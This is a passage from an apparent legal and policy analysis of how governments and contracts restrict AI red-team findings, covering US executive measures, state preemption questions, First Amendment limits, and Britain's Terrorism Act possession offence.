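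It also calls for nondisclosure terms in the voluntary framework, which might limit what developers can say about findings from the government's tests. Outsiders can't check this because the White House didn't publish the framework after announcing in August that it was complete. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" something to everyone. Companies accepted the arrangement at a White House meeting that week, but Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. Small developers would find it hard to volunteer without seeing the terms.

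On June 5 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs national security agencies to form partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises. Agencies must also write standard testing methods "at appropriate classification levels", and a classified annex was due within 90 days. None of this covers a company's independent tests, but outputs from a joint exercise could easily count as produced by or for the government. The memorandum also gives officials leverage through contracts, because it directs agencies to end them with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

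Officials also restricted findings without classifying them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on June 9 that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Journal*, named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials responsible. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish where possible. Budd noted in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) that CAISI's public reports had exposed security weaknesses in Chinese models that American businesses might otherwise have adopted. Some of CAISI's results may well be hazardous, but the instruction also stops it from publishing those that aren't.

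### Whether states can act

States have filled part of the gap with laws on safety policies and incident reports. Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act could displace some state rules on nuclear information through field preemption, which bars states from regulating a subject Congress has taken over entirely, even with rules that agree with federal law. The Act already punishes people for communicating nuclear weapons data, and Zhang and Henderson say it has no general clause preserving state law. Their example of a state rule that could be displaced is SB 1047, a California bill that would have held developers liable for mass casualties from weapons their models helped someone create. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

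The argument is strong against a state that tries to decide which nuclear facts are secret, but weaker against a law that makes companies pay for harm. In 1984 the Supreme Court let the estate of Karen Silkwood, a worker contaminated with plutonium, seek punitive damages under state law, even though the federal government controls nuclear safety. SB 1047's liability rule looks more like that lawsuit than like a state secrecy law. Reporting rules such as California's SB 53 are safer still, since they don't require anyone to withhold nuclear information. The Atomic Energy Act would not displace state laws on toxins, viruses or software flaws.

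Congress could temporarily override certain state AI laws under a bipartisan draft that the law firm Pillsbury (2026) described in June. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Representative Lieu's office, describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would set one national standard for auditing the most advanced developers and reporting catastrophic risks. Until Congress passes such a law, the state laws remain the main public rules on what large developers must report.

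### Contracts and quiet requests

No statute covers most outputs, so legal power over them comes mainly from private agreements. A contract can restrict every output from the moment of creation, whatever its subject, as OpenAI's agreement with its outside biology testers does. It can also require the other party to delete its copies by a fixed date. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and they can change it whenever they like. If both sides prefer secrecy, neither will ask a judge whether the secrecy is justified.

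Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company's promise about how it secures hazardous outputs could therefore become enforceable if the framework includes it. The law also bars developers from using contracts to stop certain safety employees from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, though outside testers may not have that protection.

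Informal requests are harder to check because they leave little to examine. Mayer Brown reports that on the day Commerce eased the Mythos restrictions, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company called this a "short-term step". Graylin and Rosenwasser, who identify the model as OpenAI's GPT-5.6, say the administration extended its restrictions to OpenAI. Both descriptions can be fair, since a company may not feel free to refuse a request just after the government has cut off a rival's best models. The requests reportedly made later in the year to pause cryptography research raise the same doubt.

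The First Amendment limits such pressure, but the people who lose access to information because of it have trouble suing. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court held that social media users lacked standing because they couldn't show that official pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to cause them future harm. A researcher who wanted a withheld red-team finding would face the same obstacle, since developers nearly always have their own reasons for keeping such findings private. The company would have a better case, but by suing it would risk losing licenses, contracts and goodwill.

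A secrecy order under the 1951 Act names the invention, expires unless renewed, and lets the inventor claim compensation. An official's phone call to a developer provides none of that. Congressional committees can ask about such calls, and journalists sometimes learn of them, but both depend on someone deciding to talk. A written request with a reason and an end date would let an inspector general or a committee review the matter later without opening the dangerous file.

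### Britain's possession offence

British law covers private possession much more directly. Under the Terrorism Act, possessing information useful to a terrorist carries up to 15 years in prison, as does viewing it online. The information doesn't have to be secret or new, so a manual that anyone can download may qualify even if it adds almost nothing to the reader's capabilities.

Prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant sympathized with terrorists. The House of Lords confirmed this in 2009 in *R v G*, where a mentally ill prisoner had collected bomb-making information to annoy his guards. The judges held that this was not a reasonable excuse. But they limited the offence to information that by its nature calls for an explanation. That excludes train timetables and probably most of the thriller premises in a red-team log.

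A reasonable excuse is a complete defense, and once a defendant raises evidence of one, the prosecution has to disprove it. Since 2019 the Act has expressly listed journalism and academic research as reasonable excuses, along with cases where the person had no reason to believe that the document contained such information. That last provision might protect an engineer who stored a log without knowing what was in it, but it would hardly help the colleague who had told the software to ask for attack plans. The list doesn't mention commercial safety testing, though it isn't exhaustive. The Director of Public Prosecutions must also consent to a prosecution, which makes a case against a well-run laboratory unlikely.

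Britain has its own export controls and can order inventors to keep patent applications secret. *AI and Intellectual Property*, from the barristers' chambers 3PB, observes that Parliament designed these rules for physical goods and human inventors, so they raise many of the same questions as their American equivalents. A developer that keeps a file of non-nuclear attack plans in San Francisco generally needs no permission to hold it. If the developer sends a copy to its London office, it may need an American export license, and the staff who open the file there will need a reasonable excuse.
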